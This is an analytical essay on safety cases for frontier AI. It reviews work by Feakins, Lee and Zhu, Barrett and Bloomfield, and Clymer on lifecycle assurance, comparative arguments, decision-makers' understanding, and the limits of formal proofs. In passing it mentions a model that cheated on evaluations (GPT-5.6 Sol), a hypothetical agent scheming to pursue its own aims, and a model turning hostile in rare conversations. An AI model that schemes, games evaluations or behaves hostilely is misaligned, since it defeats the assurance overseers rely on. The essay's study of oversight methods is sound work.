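Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method. Early proposals justified safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other safety-critical industries. The York researchers argue that this justification works only if AI developers also use those industries' techniques.

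Their main complaint is that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They write that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. An AI developer's safety case should likewise cover training decisions, such as changing the methods or data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and continue until the model is retired.

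The inability argument has this gap, and a prover would not reveal it. None of its four premises covers how the developers trained the model, and the conclusion follows without such a premise. But if training records showed that the developers had trained the model on thousands of reports about cyber attacks, an assessor would have reason to doubt that a failed test revealed its full ability. The records would not appear in the prover's list of premises, so a reader might conclude that the case doesn't need them.

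OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the complaint because they apply before and during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The November statement describes reviews at every stage, which is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues quote him as saying that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They think his criticism applies to "paper safety", where a case is a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

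This reply is only partly convincing, because the RAF Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an established tradition of safety engineering. Established methods may make paper safety less likely, but people who want a particular answer can misuse them too.

### Comparing a system with an uncertified one

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for building AI safety cases from reusable parts. It sorts claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven. A capability claim, for example, might rest on a comparative argument and evidence from tests. The types can overlap, and developers combine them using templates for problems that recur in AI, such as deciding whether to redeploy a model after an update. The paper illustrates the method with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

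Some researchers believe that AI weakens the deductive basis of safety arguments because developers discover some capabilities only after training, and because a model's behaviour can change with its instructions or further training. The supplier of a model may also update it without the knowledge of the company using it. Assessors therefore have to rely more on statistics, analogies and inferences to the best explanation.

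The contrast with older industries is less sharp than this suggests. Holloway made the same point about safety arguments in general, and Lee and colleagues accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and changing conditions. With AI, the system under assessment may also change. The formulas in the inability argument do not specify which version of the model failed the test, so an update to the model could make the conclusion false while the formulas stay the same.

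Another difficulty is that evaluators often have no agreed right answers against which to judge an AI system. They may argue instead that it is no riskier than whatever it replaces. Rushby's method of adding the missing condition works well on this argument:

```
risk(new) <= risk(old) AND acceptable(old)
    IMPLIES acceptable(new)
```

The second condition is easy to overlook. Lee and colleagues note that many of the existing systems, human or automated, were never formally certified. A developer might have good evidence that the AI system makes no more mistakes than the officials who used to evaluate the bids, but no evidence that the officials' error rate was acceptable. Writing the condition as a formula shows the assessor what to ask for, but writing it in English would work equally well.

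Lee and colleagues also propose software to help build, validate and store AI safety cases. Government bodies or accredited third parties would use the validator to check whether a case is complete and consistent, whether its evidence is authentic and whether its safeguards still work. Checking the safeguards would require current data from the deployed system, which Lee and colleagues plan to provide by linking claims to live measurements.

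### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A manager can approve a valid, consistent and up-to-date case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, see this as a growing danger. Writing a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system. Now that there is less time for scrutiny and AI generates many of the documents, a case may look coherent even though nobody understands it.

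They propose adding two documents to a decision. The first extends an Assurance 2.0 safety case with claims about why the available understanding is good enough. The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker, which is itself a small safety case. In simplified form, its argument is:

```
I understand enough to make this decision.
  I understand the argument that the system is safe.
  I understand the system and where it will operate.
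  I understand the decision and what follows if it is wrong.
  I understand why this is the right decision to consider.
```

The last subclaim has a special role because a decision-maker could understand everything else and still answer the wrong question. For each subclaim, the decision-maker has to show they can reason about the subject, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. They may rely on someone else's understanding of part of the case, but they have to say so and justify it.

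Decision-makers also list what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on each item. A program could check that they have dealt with every gap they marked as important, but not that they marked the right ones. In one of the paper's sample entries, the decision-maker does not know how an evaluation works internally, but records that only its result matters. That would have been a serious mistake with GPT-5.6 Sol, where the result depended on how the evaluation treated cheating.

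Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The risk was that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own aims. The researchers role-played the scenario and were able to produce both documents. Producing them also changed the system design, the safety argument and the decision. They concluded that companies like RobotCorp would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which frontier developers do not currently make available for this purpose.

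The trial shows that the method's designers can apply it to an invented company, but not that the method distinguishes managers who understand a safety case from those who do not. The researchers devised tests for this, such as showing a manager plausible but logically flawed automated output to see whether the manager notices the flaw, but they have not yet tried these tests on anyone.

They warn of "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because its authors left out awkward facts. A consistency check cannot detect such omissions. If a test result contradicts the rest of the case, deleting the result removes the contradiction, and the remaining premises pass the check.

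### Formality where knowledge is thin

Supporters of safety cases for AI think explicit arguments are most useful when people know little about a system. In the forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

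Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 10,000 independent conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. If the public then has a million conversations with the model every day, it will turn hostile in about ten of them. A developer who has to write down why a clean test implies safe use is more likely to notice this than one who only files the test report.

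Barrett and colleagues found some support for this view when they applied their method to a much more uncertain argument, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They could still ask what the argument rested on, even though it was based on theory rather than measurements. This was again the researchers' own analysis, and it did not test whether the method leads to better decisions.

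The opposite worry is that formality makes weak knowledge look strong. The same forum post warns that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. Symbols can add to the problem. In the formulas, `capable` is either true or false, but a real model may succeed on one attempt in five, or only with expert help. A prover does not flag this simplification. Barrett and colleagues accept such simplifications if they are "true enough" for the decision, and recommend searching for them deliberately.

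Numbers can mislead in the same way. If assessors had 95 per cent confidence in each of the four premises of the inability argument, their doubts would add up to at most 20 per cent, leaving at least 80 per cent confidence in the conclusion. The arithmetic is correct, but it is hard to see where the 95 per cent for "the testers drew out its full ability" would come from. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the measured result varied more than twentyfold depending on how it was scored.

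Both sides seem right about different parts of the method. Listing the premises helps people find what they don't know, and they can do this in plain English. Translating four sentences into symbols and running a prover adds little except a certificate that a busy manager could mistake for evidence about the model. Software is more useful when the developer has to recheck hundreds of claims for every new version of a model. Even then, somebody would have to choose a rule for scoring cheating when setting up the checks, and the software would apply it to each new version until somebody questioned it.
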